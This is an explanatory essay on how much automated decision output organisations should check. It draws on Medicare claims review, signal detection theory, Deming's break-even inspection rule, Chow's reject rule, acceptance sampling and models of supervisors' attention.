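# When checking every automated decision pays, and when it wastes effort

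## Checking automated decisions: the terms and the costs

Organisations that let software make decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or grant a benefit, must also choose how much of its output people should check. They can check all of it, a random sample, only the cases that look doubtful or expensive, or none of it, and each option has costs.

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays more than one billion claims a year, according to *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Every claim passes through automated rules, called "edits", that deny a claim if, for example, it lacks a required field or bills for two services that do not belong together. Trained clinicians and coders read the medical records behind fewer than 1 per cent of claims, but the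 Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, may review every claim from a provider it suspects.

Having a person read each of the remaining claims would catch some errors, since many improper claims look fine until somebody reads the patient's records and judges whether the treatment was necessary. But if each review took ten minutes (an invented figure, and probably too low), a billion reviews would occupy about 100,000 people full time for a year, and they would spend most of it confirming correct payments.

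### Automated decisions and ways of checking them

"Automated decision" has a broad and a narrow use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), applies the term to any system that makes decisions by machine, whether it uses machine learning or fixed rules, so Medicare's edits qualify. UK law is narrower. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which implies that clicking an approval button may not count. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reserves the term for solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The EDPS similarly considers a process automatic in effect if an operator accepts an output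 mainly because a machine produced it.

A cross-check compares an automated output with other information before anyone relies on it. That information must be independent of what the system has already processed. A Medicare reviewer, for example, learns nothing new by rereading the claim form and needs the patient's chart, which can contradict it. The checker can be a person or another program, and *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) proposes choosing between them based on speed, reliability, cost and precision.

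Exhaustive checking, or 100% inspection, covers every output. Sampling covers a random part, and its purpose is to estimate the error rate, p, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. CMS draws such a sample every year. In 2025 it held about 37,500 claims, roughly one in 30,000, as MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains. From it CMS estimated that 6.6 per cent of spending in traditional Medicare, or $28.8 billion, was improper. (That is a share of money, not of claims, and 68 per cent of it came from missing or insufficient paperwork, so some of the underlying care may have been perfectly proper.)

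Such a small fraction can be enough because the precision of a random sample depends on the number of items in it and hardly at all on the number left out. For a simple random sample of n items, the standard error of the measured error rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). An office that samples 1,000 claims and finds 5 per cent wrong can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, whether it decides 10,000 claims a day or a million.

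Selective checking covers only the outputs most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong, so it needs some signal to select on. EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that passes a case to an official when a claimant's declared income conflicts with income records. In *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), the reviewer starts with the outputs in which the software has stated the least confidence. Ahuja argues that if the software states no confidence, the reviewer has no basis for skipping any output and must check them all. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an office can still select by what is at stake, such as by reading every claim above $50,000, or by the claimant's record, as CMS does with providers it suspects. A checklist from EDPS (2026) also ties effort to the stakes, with formal and robust oversight where people's rights are at high risk and lighter oversight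 elsewhere.

Organisations that check only suspicious cases still need to sample, because the error rate among those cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest. Organisations can also move from one method to another as they learn. Home health agencies in a six-state Medicare trial start by having all their claims reviewed, either before submission or after payment. Those that comply with the rules for six months may switch to lighter review, such as a spot check of 5 per cent of their claims.

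### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose an office's software decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and that checkers read every one. They catch 80 per cent of the wrong outputs, which is their detection rate, h. They also reject 2 per cent of the correct outputs, and each such rejection is a false overturn. With these invented figures, a day's work looks like this:

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
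|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 400 errors caught | 100 errors missed | 500 |
| Output is correct | 190 correct outputs overturned | 9,310 correct outputs confirmed | 9,500 |

The table comes from signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls the four cells hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The last term is confusing here because the checker rejects the suspicion of an error and so accepts the output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

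Without checkers, the office would have made 500 wrong decisions. With them it makes 290, made up of the 100 errors they missed and the 190 they introduced, assuming that they properly correct every error they catch. If the software improves until only 1 per cent of its outputs are wrong, and the checkers perform as before, they catch 80 of the 100 errors but overturn 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The day's total is then 218 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the software would have made alone. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, notes that human overseers sometimes introduce errors into accurate AI outputs. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on what each kind of mistake costs, which the break-even calculation takes into account.

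How readily a checker rejects things is separate from how well the checker tells right from wrong. Wixted imagines two people taking a memory test. One says they recognise 84 per cent of the faces seen earlier and 16 per cent of the new ones. The other says they recognise 98 per cent of the old faces but also 50 per cent of the new. The second person has a lower overall score, 74 per cent against 84, because they say yes on weaker evidence. By the theory's measure, the two tell old faces from new about equally well.

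If those two checkers worked in the claims office on the day with 500 errors, the one readier to overturn decisions would catch 70 more errors than the other but would also overturn 3,230 more correct decisions. A manager can therefore learn very little from a detection rate alone, since a checker who rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

Offices also notice some of these outcomes more easily than others. A provider or patient whose valid claim is denied can appeal, and Medicare has five levels of appeal. Hardly anybody appeals an overpayment, so overpayments that a checker misses tend to go unnoticed until an auditor looks for them.

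### What checking costs

Labour is the most obvious cost. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) puts the year's obligations for the Medicare Integrity Program at $1.6 billion, and estimates that the agency's efforts against improper payment saved Medicare $26.3 billion. These totals cover many activities, so the high return doesn't show whether CMS should read one more claim. GAO breaks down a related figure, the $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments that CMS estimates it prevented in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Staff who read claims before payment account for $27 million of it, automated denials for $132 million, and revoking or deactivating providers' right to bill for nearly $8 billion. That last figure is less certain than a count of denied claims because it is a projection of costs avoided, and CMS reads few claims. Still, most of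 the estimated benefit came from finding bad providers, and very little from reading individual claims.

Checking a decision delays it, which can cost money or cause harm even when the checker finds nothing wrong. By law, Medicare's contractors must pay a "clean" claim, one with no errors or gaps that require further investigation, within 30 days or pay interest. A patient waiting for approval of a treatment may suffer pain or get sicker during the delay.

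False overturns cost the claimant money or care, and then cost both sides an appeal.

Checking also takes attention from other work, often from the people with the least to spare. *The Verification Shift* (2026), a University of Hong Kong article, points out that a checker has to understand the work well enough to challenge it, which usually means an experienced employee. Firms are then tempted to give the job to less experienced staff or to reward speed, and reviewers rewarded for speed tend to rubber-stamp. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?*, a summary of the economist Christian Catalini's research, describes a widening gap between AI, which produces complex work at almost no cost, and human checkers, whose speed is limited by biology. Banks already face a version of this problem, as their anti-money-laundering teams receive far more alerts than they can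 comfortably handle. Salgado-Criado suggests automating the low-priority alerts so that staff can concentrate on the critical cases.

### What leaving output unchecked costs

Errors that get through have consequences such as overpayments, underpayments and refusals of care that patients needed. An office can roughly estimate what these cost if it knows how often they happen.

The cost of repeated errors is harder to estimate. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, but a program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case the rule covers. If the rule affects half a per cent of claims in an office that decides 10,000 a day, the office makes 50 identical errors a day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer who noticed the pattern in the first week could have prevented nearly all of them, so catching one such error is worth far more than the single claim. In an interview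 reported in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares unverified output to a debt that builds up behind the scenes and eventually comes due.

Software can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the cases it receives change. Engineers call this drift, and a person who reads one case at a time may never notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates correcting single outputs from watching aggregate data over days or weeks.

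The third cost is that an office that checks nothing does not know its error rate, so it cannot work out whether checking would pay. CMS knows from Medicare's annual sample that improper payments fell from 12.7 per cent of spending in fiscal year 2012 to 6.6 per cent in 2025. The sample also shows that 24.2 per cent of payments to suppliers of medical equipment were improper, compared with 3.2 per cent of payments to hospitals for inpatient stays. An agency with a limited number of reviewers can use that difference to decide which payments to check.

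### Speed against accuracy

Managers can have the same staff check more decisions by asking them to work faster, but the staff may then miss more errors. Gaube and colleagues list too little time with the information among the factors that impair detection.

Suppose ten checkers face 2,400 claims in an eight-hour day, and 5 per cent of the claims are wrong. They can read half of the claims at four minutes each, or all of them at two minutes each. Suppose also that the faster pace lowers their detection rate from 90 to 60 per cent and raises false overturns from 1 to 3 per cent of the correct claims they read. These numbers are invented, but experiments on inspectors have measured real ones.

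| | Four minutes a claim | Two minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims read | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Errors caught | 54 | 72 |
| Errors left standing | 66 | 48 |
| Correct claims overturned | 11 | 68 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | 77 | 116 |

Halving the time per check doubles the number of checks but raises the number of errors caught by only a third. A manager who counted only the errors caught would still choose the faster pace. But when correct decisions wrongly overturned are also counted, the faster pace does much worse than the slower one and barely improves on no checking, which would leave 120 wrong decisions. This result depends on the assumed rate of false overturns. If that rate had stayed at 1 per cent, the faster pace would have ended the day with 71 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the slower pace.

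The checkers' approval is also less reliable at the faster pace. They miss one in ten of the errors in the claims they check when they spend four minutes on each claim, and four in ten when they spend two. This matters if people who handle the claims later treat approval as a reason not to look again.

### Checking before a decision takes effect, and auditing afterwards

Medicare has traditionally paid claims first, reviewed some of them later and tried to recover any overpayments, a practice known as "pay and chase". More recently, CMS has added earlier checks. These include prepayment review, in which staff examine a claim before Medicare pays it, and prior authorization, in which the provider asks for approval before treating the patient.

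An audit after the event delays nobody, and the auditor can review many decisions together. How well it protects the organisation depends on reversibility, meaning how easily the organisation can undo a wrong decision. When a Medicare contractor seeks repayment, a hospital that bills every week will probably still be operating, but a sham supplier will probably have disappeared. GAO reports that in 2023 and 2024, 15 providers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS suspended payment early and says this stopped over 99 per cent of the money from going out. An auditor a year later would have had to trace the money before recovering it. EDPS considers the period before an output takes effect critical for much the same reason, because an operator can still prevent the harm.

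Early checks can also change what people submit. CMS estimates that prior authorization reduced payments for a group of services that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery, by 21 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Some of the reduction is presumably abuse that providers no longer attempt, but some may be treatment that patients needed and did not get, and it is impossible to tell how much of each from the fall in spending alone.

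Delaying a decision to check it can cause irreversible harm. Medicare's newest prior-authorization trial, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests in parts of six states, exempts emergency care and any service whose delay would put patients at substantial risk. Under preclaim review, which MedPAC also describes, the provider may treat the patient at once, and Medicare's contractor reviews the case before the provider submits the claim. This avoids much of the problem because the review delays only the payment, which can wait.

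## The break-even rule: when inspecting every item costs less than inspecting none

A factory that buys parts has much the same choice as a claims office. It can test every part on arrival, or send them all to the production line untested and repair whatever fails because of a bad part. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis* (the Spanish edition of his 1982 book *Out of the Crisis*), worked out which costs less.

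### Deming's rule

Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, p the share of parts that are bad, and k2 the cost of letting a bad part through, which covers taking the finished product apart, repairing it, reassembling it and testing it again. The factory also pays k to find a good replacement for each bad part, no matter when the fault is found.

If the factory inspects every part, it spends k1 + pk per part on average. If it inspects none, it spends p(k2 + k). The term pk appears in both and cancels, so inspection is cheaper when

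p > k1/k2

The fraction k1/k2 is the break-even error rate. The factory should inspect every part if its error rate is above k1/k2, and none if it is below. Inspecting half the parts costs something in between, because each inspection saves or loses the same amount on average. Close to the break-even rate the choice hardly matters, and Deming would then inspect everything to gather information faster.

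The derivation makes several assumptions. Deming considers one kind of part at a time. A bad part always makes the product fail its final test, a good part never does, and the factory tests every product before shipping it. The supplier provides spares. The inspector finds every bad part. The supplier's process is in "statistical control", which means that the share of bad parts varies only by chance around a steady average. If that average shifts, Deming applies the rule only when the share of bad parts in every delivery falls on the same side of the break-even rate.

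For automated decisions, the final test is probably the hardest of these assumptions to accept. A television with a bad circuit fails at the end of the line, but a claims office has no test that reveals all its remaining errors, and many overpayments are never found. Its k2 has to average the cost of errors over both those that are eventually found and those that never are, and the cost of the second group is hard to estimate.

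### Television circuits and department-store transactions

One of Deming's clients, a television manufacturer, tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge found one or two bad circuits per 10,000 in his recent figures, so Deming took the defect rate p as 0.00015. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30. The break-even rate was therefore 0.30/30, or 1 per cent, and the actual rate was far below it. For every million circuits, the company spent $300,000 on tests to avoid 150 repairs that would have cost a total of $4,500. It wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 for a set with 60 circuits, which Deming put at almost 10 per cent of the cost of making the set. The engineer said he tested the circuits because the supplier lacked the equipment for such strict tests, but the supplier was evidently making good circuits without it.

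The second example came from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter that summarises the rule, sets it in a department store. Checking a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting a mistake after the work has moved to another section costs $500 on average, and about one transaction in 1,000 contains a mistake. The break-even rate is 0.25/500, or one in 2,000, which is below the actual rate, so the store should check every transaction. For every 100,000 transactions, it spends $25,000 on checks and avoids $50,000 of corrections.

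Checking every item pays in the store, even with only one error in 1,000, because an error there costs 2,000 times as much as a check. In the television factory, an error costs 100 times as much as a check. The break-even rule depends on this ratio as much as on the error rate.

SPC for Excel suggests demonstrating this with playing cards. Each player deals 15 cards, and every club is a defect, so p is 25 per cent. If inspection costs $1 and repairs cost $10, inspecting every card costs about $20 on average and inspecting none costs about $42. If inspection costs $2 and repairs cost $5, inspecting every card costs about $40 on average and inspecting none costs about $29, so the players should stop inspecting even though the defect rate hasn't changed.

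The arithmetic barely changes when a bad part ruins the product beyond repair. Deming advised a company that bought 20,000 rods a week for coating. Inspecting a rod cost 7 cents, a bad one led to a loss of $15, and about 1 per cent were bad. Inspecting every rod cost just over 7 cents a rod, compared with about 15 cents a rod for inspecting none.

### Checkers who miss errors or reject good work

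Real checkers miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions, so the rule needs more terms. Let c be the cost of a check and L the loss an office avoids by catching an error. As before, h is the detection rate. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the checker overturns, and F the cost of each such mistake.

A check meets a wrong output with probability p and catches it with probability h, so its average benefit is p·h·L. It always costs c. With probability 1 − p the output was correct, and then the checker spoils it with probability f, at a cost of F. Checking pays if

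p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, (c + fF)/(hL + fF). For a perfect checker, h is 1 and f is 0, so the rate reduces to c/L, which is Deming's fraction.

In the store, p·L is 50 cents. A perfect checker therefore earns the store 25 cents per transaction after the cost of the check, but a checker who catches only half the mistakes earns it nothing. Deming himself warns that people who verify this sort of work may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. At two in three the gain is about 8 cents. And if the checker also overturns one correct transaction in 1,000, at $50 each, the store needs a detection rate of 60 per cent just to break even. So the example that is supposed to show when to check everything is close to being an example of when not to. (Deming's remedy was to have two people do the calculation separately and let a machine compare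 the results.)

False overturns can make checking harmful even when it costs nothing. The checkers in the earlier claims office example catch 80 per cent of errors and overturn 2 per cent of correct decisions. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and checks are free, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 per cent. Checking therefore left the office with more wrong decisions once its software's error rate fell to 1 per cent. If each check costs $4 and each mistake $200, the break-even rate rises to 4.9 per cent, whereas Deming's simple ratio gives 2 per cent.

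*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI programs that verify citations, describes the same problem in practice. When fewer citations are bad, false alarms make up a larger share of what a program flags. Language models are therefore worth using as verifiers only in a few settings, such as batches where bad citations are common or workflows where a person later filters out the false alarms. They also cost about 100 times as much per citation as simple rule-based tools.

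An office cannot infer h and f from how well someone does the original work. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two language models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. When they reviewed a third model's answers to those questions, one finished with 51 more correct answers than the other.

Deming's method for comparing a cheap test with a trusted one would work here. He puts 200 items through both tests, counts the bad items that the cheap test passed and the good ones it rejected, and assigns a cost to each kind of disagreement. An office could likewise give its checkers decisions that an expert has already settled. Two hundred random decisions would be too few, though, because if 5 per cent of them were wrong, the estimate of h would be based on only ten errors.

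### Why an average error rate misleads

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and flags 500 of them as doubtful. Four per cent of the flagged decisions are wrong, as are 0.05 per cent of the others. A check costs $2, an error costs $500, and the checker is perfect, so the break-even error rate is 0.4 per cent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
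| Expected errors | 20 | 4.75 | 24.75 |
| Error rate | 4% | 0.05% | about 0.25% |
| Cost of checking them | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| Losses avoided | $10,000 | $2,375 | $12,375 |
| Gain or loss from checking | +$9,000 | −$16,625 | −$7,625 |

A manager who knew only the average error rate, 0.25 per cent, would correctly conclude that checking everything loses money. But by the same rule the manager would then check nothing, and the office would give up $9,000. The error rate among the flagged decisions is so far above break-even that checking them would pay even if the checker caught only slightly more than one error in ten.

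A manager who relies on the average can also check too much. If 10 per cent of the flagged decisions were wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.55 per cent, and checking all 10,000 decisions would gain $7,375, compared with $24,000 from checking only the flagged ones.

The flag itself has to be cheap. In Deming's example, a factory has a cheap test that costs 10 cents and a proper one that costs $1.20. It sets the cheap test so strictly that it passes nothing the proper test would reject, and gives the proper test only to the parts that fail. If 40 per cent fail the cheap test, the average cost per part drops from $1.20 to 58 cents. Software flags rarely catch every error, and in the table they miss nearly five.

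### Chow's rule

The same reasoning can be applied to each item separately. Engineers who build classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) call the result Chow's rule, after Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A classifier may either label an item or "reject" it, which means declining to answer and usually passing the item to a person. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule as declining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining.

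*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two categories in which declining to label an item costs a fifth as much as an error. The program labels an item positive if the probability that it is positive exceeds 80 per cent, negative if that probability is below 20 per cent, and otherwise declines. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $500, the program should let a decision stand only if it is at least 99.6 per cent likely to be right. This rule applies Deming's fraction to each item's own chance of being wrong.

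But the rule needs the true probabilities, and software supplies only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports that this gave better results on remote-sensing images. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), also calls the rule inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. An overconfident program could report 99.9 per cent confidence in a group of decisions of which 2 per cent are wrong, and the office would accept them all without checking.

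An office can test for this by checking a random sample at each level of stated confidence, but it may need a very large sample. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) examines the limits on measuring calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For a model that gets 16 per cent of 14,042 benchmark exam questions wrong, Wang estimates that the smallest measurable difference in accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, while the smallest measurable calibration error is about 2.8. An office whose threshold is 0.4 per cent would learn little from a test that coarse. It would probably do better to measure error rates directly in a few broad groups, such as flagged and not flagged.

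An office with a fixed number of reviewers must also rank the cases that qualify for review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the office should consider how easily a reviewer can fix each error as well as how likely the error is.

### When the all-or-none rule fails

The all-or-none result requires every item to have the same costs and the same independent chance of being wrong. Under those conditions, it holds even if inspectors make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are also independent. It can fail if quality changes over time, if the total cost is not the sum of the costs for each item, or if inspecting one item gives information about another.

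Drift is simple to handle if it follows a trend, because the factory can see the break-even point approaching on its charts. A supplier whose quality swings unpredictably across the break-even rate is harder to handle. For this "state of chaos", Deming recommends rules that Joyce Orsini devised in a 1982 dissertation at New York University. The factory tests everything if a bad part costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. Between those ratios, it tests 200 parts from each delivery, and the rest only if it finds a bad one. The television factory's ratio was 100, so with an erratic supplier it would have tested 200 circuits per delivery. At its usual error rate, about 97 per cent of deliveries would have passed without further testing.

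Deming says these rules cost considerably less than inspecting everything. But they make the workload uneven, because inspectors have little to do while samples are clean and far too much when a sample contains a defect. A claims office that used them would need reviewers available at short notice.

Deming expected factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, applied the break-even rule to several production lines and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But several lines did not improve enough over a long period to do without it.

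Several errors in the same product can cost less together than they would separately. Deming describes a car boot with 70 welded joints. A welder who fails once in 2,100 joints is doing excellent work, yet about one boot in 30 leaks. The factory pays per leaking boot, so a second bad weld in the same boot adds little cost. Errors can also cost more together than separately, for example if 100 wrong letters to customers cause a scandal that one would not.

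The stage of production matters too. Deming suggests that the cost of correcting an error can grow perhaps tenfold with each stage, so a factory may need to inspect everything at one stage and nothing at another. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* proves that, under certain conditions, the cheapest plan for a whole production line is to inspect either all or none of the batch at each stage.

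Finally, whether the rule holds depends on what a sample reveals about the rest of the batch. Deming imagines drawing a batch at random from a bowl of red and white balls, then splitting it into a sample and a remainder. If the share of red balls in the bowl is already known, the sample is no guide to the remainder. A sample with 17 red balls leaves, on average, as many in the remainder as a sample with none. Deming calls this theorem startling because it means that a factory with a stable supplier and good records might as well toss a coin as use a sample to decide which deliveries to screen.

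When errors are not independent, finding one changes the chance of finding others. I. D. Hill pointed out in 1960 that if one of 20 machines makes only bad parts, and each batch contains one part from every machine, then every batch has exactly one bad part. An inspector who finds that part in a sample knows the rest of the batch is good, so the usual practice of screening the rest after a bad sample would be the reverse of what is needed. In software, the dependence usually runs the other way, because a faulty rule that produces one error is likely to have produced more.

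### Acceptance sampling

Many manufacturers have inspected some items rather than all or none. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than a set number of them are bad. Otherwise the buyer may return the batch, pay less for it, scrap it or inspect every item.

The best-known scheme is Military Standard 105D, which the US Department of Defense published in 1963. The department cancelled its standard in 1995, and a nearly identical civilian one replaced it (Cook, 2022, *ASQ/ANSI Z1.4 sampling procedures*). The buyer chooses an "acceptable quality level", a share of bad items at which most batches should pass, and looks up the sample size and the limit on bad items in the sample in a table.

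Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D* describes a supplier whose batches contain 500 items, 5 per cent of them bad. Inspectors test 20 items and accept the batch if no more than two are bad, which happens 92.5 per cent of the time. Even if they inspect every item in the batches that fail, they look at only about 11 per cent of all items, so the great majority of bad ones get through.

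The standard also has switching rules, which adjust the effort to the supplier's record:

- After ten accepted batches in a row with few enough bad items in total, the inspector may move to "reduced" inspection, with much smaller samples, provided that production is continuous and the responsible authority agrees.
- If two of the last five batches failed, the inspector must move to "tightened" inspection, usually with the same sample size but a stricter limit.
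- Five accepted batches in a row restore normal inspection. If ten batches pass without a return to normal, sampling stops until the supplier improves.

An office could treat each day's automated decisions as a batch and use the same rules. They would not minimise its costs, because the standard takes no account of costs. In a companion paper, *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (1974), Brown and Rutemiller price a process in which 4 per cent of items are bad. The standard's plan costs $1.36 per item and full inspection costs $1.60, so they conclude that sampling saves money. They do not price a third option. A bad item that nobody catches costs $30, so inspecting nothing would cost 4 per cent of $30, or $1.20, which beats both. (A stricter plan in the same paper comes out at $1.18, but only because it often halts sampling, and the assumed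 cost of a halt prices full inspection at 60 cents an item, half the usual figure.)

Deming thought the standard's only evident purpose was to penalize suppliers financially when quality slipped. That seems a little harsh, since Brown and Rutemiller describe sampling as a guard against sudden deterioration. But when the error rate is steady at 4 per cent, there is no sudden deterioration for sampling to detect.

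### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an office checks n random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate. When p is small, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 checks with no errors found, the office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. If its checkers catch only a share h of errors, the bound becomes 3/(hn), so an office whose checkers miss half the errors needs 600 such checks to reach the same conclusion.

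By this standard, the television manufacturer would have needed about 300 clean tests to show that it was below its break-even rate of 1 per cent, and it had tested many times that number. A store would need 6,000 clean tests to show that it was below one error in 2,000.

The cost of such a demonstration does not depend on the price of a check. The break-even rate for a perfect checker is c/L, so the office needs about 3L/c clean checks, and at c each they cost 3L in total. If an error costs $500, the office must spend about $1,500 to show that full checking is unnecessary. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a day can do this easily, but one that makes 300 a year may not be able to, since at $2 a check it would need 750 checks. The sample will probably be clean only if the true error rate is well below the break-even rate. At half the break-even rate, a sample of this size contains at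 least one error about 78 per cent of the time.

Very low error rates are even harder to measure. Deming calculates that an inspector must examine 80,000 parts and find 16 bad ones to estimate a rate of one in 5,000 with a standard error of 25 per cent, and by then the process may have changed. Similarly, Wang proves that no method can detect that a model's confidence is wrong with fewer labelled cases than roughly one divided by the error rate. Software that is updated every month may never stay the same long enough to collect that many cases.

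Deming's solution is to measure parts instead of just passing or failing them. A hundred measurements a day can show that a dimension is drifting towards its limit before the machine makes a bad part. A claims office could similarly chart its average payment or the share of claims it denies, although either might shift for reasons other than error.

### Errors with a common cause and isolated errors

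Deming's rule counts only what a check saves on the item being checked. This undervalues checks that uncover systematic errors, which the software repeats whenever the same conditions arise.

The faulty rule in the earlier example affects half a per cent of an office's 10,000 daily claims. If each error costs $50 and each check costs $2, a check saves 25 cents on average, so by Deming's rule the office should check nothing. But by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound, 600 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected claim. Those checks cost $1,200 in total, while the faulty rule costs $625,000 a year. One small sample is therefore well worth its cost, even though checking every claim would cost eight times what it saved.

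Deming allows for this, though not in the formula. He insists that a factory with a policy of no inspection should still look at incoming material, perhaps skipping some deliveries, and compare its results with the supplier's. SPC for Excel repeats the warning.

The investment is worthwhile only if somebody traces the error to its source. In one factory that Deming advised, inspectors repaired faulty pieces themselves and could not keep up. Workers knew that inspectors would deal with their defects, and the factory paid them by the piece regardless. Deming told the managers to send faulty work back to the person who had made it. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, a page on his management ideas, quotes his description of the older approach: "you burn the toast, I'll scrape." A reviewer who corrects the software's mistakes without reporting them also leaves their cause in place.

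Isolated errors, such as a scanner misreading one digit on one form, have no shared cause to fix. A sample of 600 claims in 10,000 catches 6 per cent of these errors and doesn't help the office locate the others. The office can find the rest only by checking every claim or by using some signal, such as an unusually large payment, that points to the affected ones.

The chance of finding an isolated error depends on the share of items checked rather than the number. If a generated summary contains 20 statements and one is false, a person who checks ten at random has an even chance of finding it. With one false statement in 200, the same ten checks would find it only one time in 20. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends that libraries and archives increase checking in proportion to the number of claims in an AI-generated text or limit the text's length. Its simulations assume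 that the checker never errs, so real reviewers would do worse.

### Catastrophic and uncertain losses

All of these calculations need a figure for L, and often nobody has a good one. Deming says that when a faulty product reaches a customer, the repair is only a small part of the cost. Most of it is lost future business from that customer and everyone who hears the story, which he considers impossible to estimate. An organisation may also leave out losses that fall on other people. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so if L covers only the insurer's own losses, checking no refusals will be the cheapest option under the formula.

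Rare, very large losses can dominate the average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,100, so with a $2 check the break-even error rate is 0.18 per cent, down from 2 per cent if every error cost $100. An office that estimated L from 50 past errors would probably have seen no $1 million error, and would then set its threshold about 11 times too high.

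It sometimes helps to work out how large L would have to be for checking to pay. If one output in 100,000 is wrong, a check costs $2, the checker catches 80 per cent of errors and false overturns are negligible, the threshold is $250,000. A hospital may be unable to say exactly what a fatal dosing error costs, but it can be confident that the cost is higher than that. If the checker also wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct outputs at $100 each, the threshold rises to $375,000, and it may rise much further if overturning a correct dose can itself kill a patient.

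Averages are also a poor guide for an organisation that a single loss could destroy. On average, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion costs the same as a certain loss of $1,000, but a company worth $500 million should not treat them alike. It may reasonably check outputs even when the error rate is well below break-even. Deming disliked mass inspection but, according to Curious Cat, accepted that 100 per cent inspection may be necessary where safety is at stake. A checker who catches 80 per cent of errors still misses one disaster in five, so the company would also want to limit what a single decision can do, for example by capping the size of automatic payments.

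## Models of how a supervisor should spend limited attention

The break-even rule evaluates each check separately, which assumes that an office can always hire another checker. But a person supervising several automated systems can look at only one at a time. Researchers first studied this problem for pilots and plant operators, asking how often they should look at each instrument.

### How often to look

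The simplest rule is to look more often at instruments whose readings change faster. The psychologist John Senders took this from the sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering. If the fastest component of a signal completes W cycles a second, 2W evenly spaced readings a second are enough to reconstruct the signal. If a gauge's fastest cycle takes ten seconds, the supervisor needs to look at it every five seconds.

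The rule also gives a measure of overload. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, the first gauge uses 8 per cent of the supervisor's time and the second about 1.3 per cent. Once the shares for all the instruments total more than 100 per cent, no supervisor can check them all as often as the rule requires.

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) also propose that the time until the next look should depend on the last reading, so a supervisor who has just seen a gauge near its limit should check it again sooner. They had not yet tested this refinement. The switching rules in acceptance sampling, which tighten inspection after bad batches, work similarly.

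Senders's basic rule treats every instrument as equally important. In 1966 Jaime Carbonell proposed looking at the instrument with the highest expected loss if ignored. For each instrument, the supervisor multiplies the chance that it has gone out of bounds since the last look by the loss that would result from missing it. Looking at one instrument resets its risk while the risks for the others keep growing.

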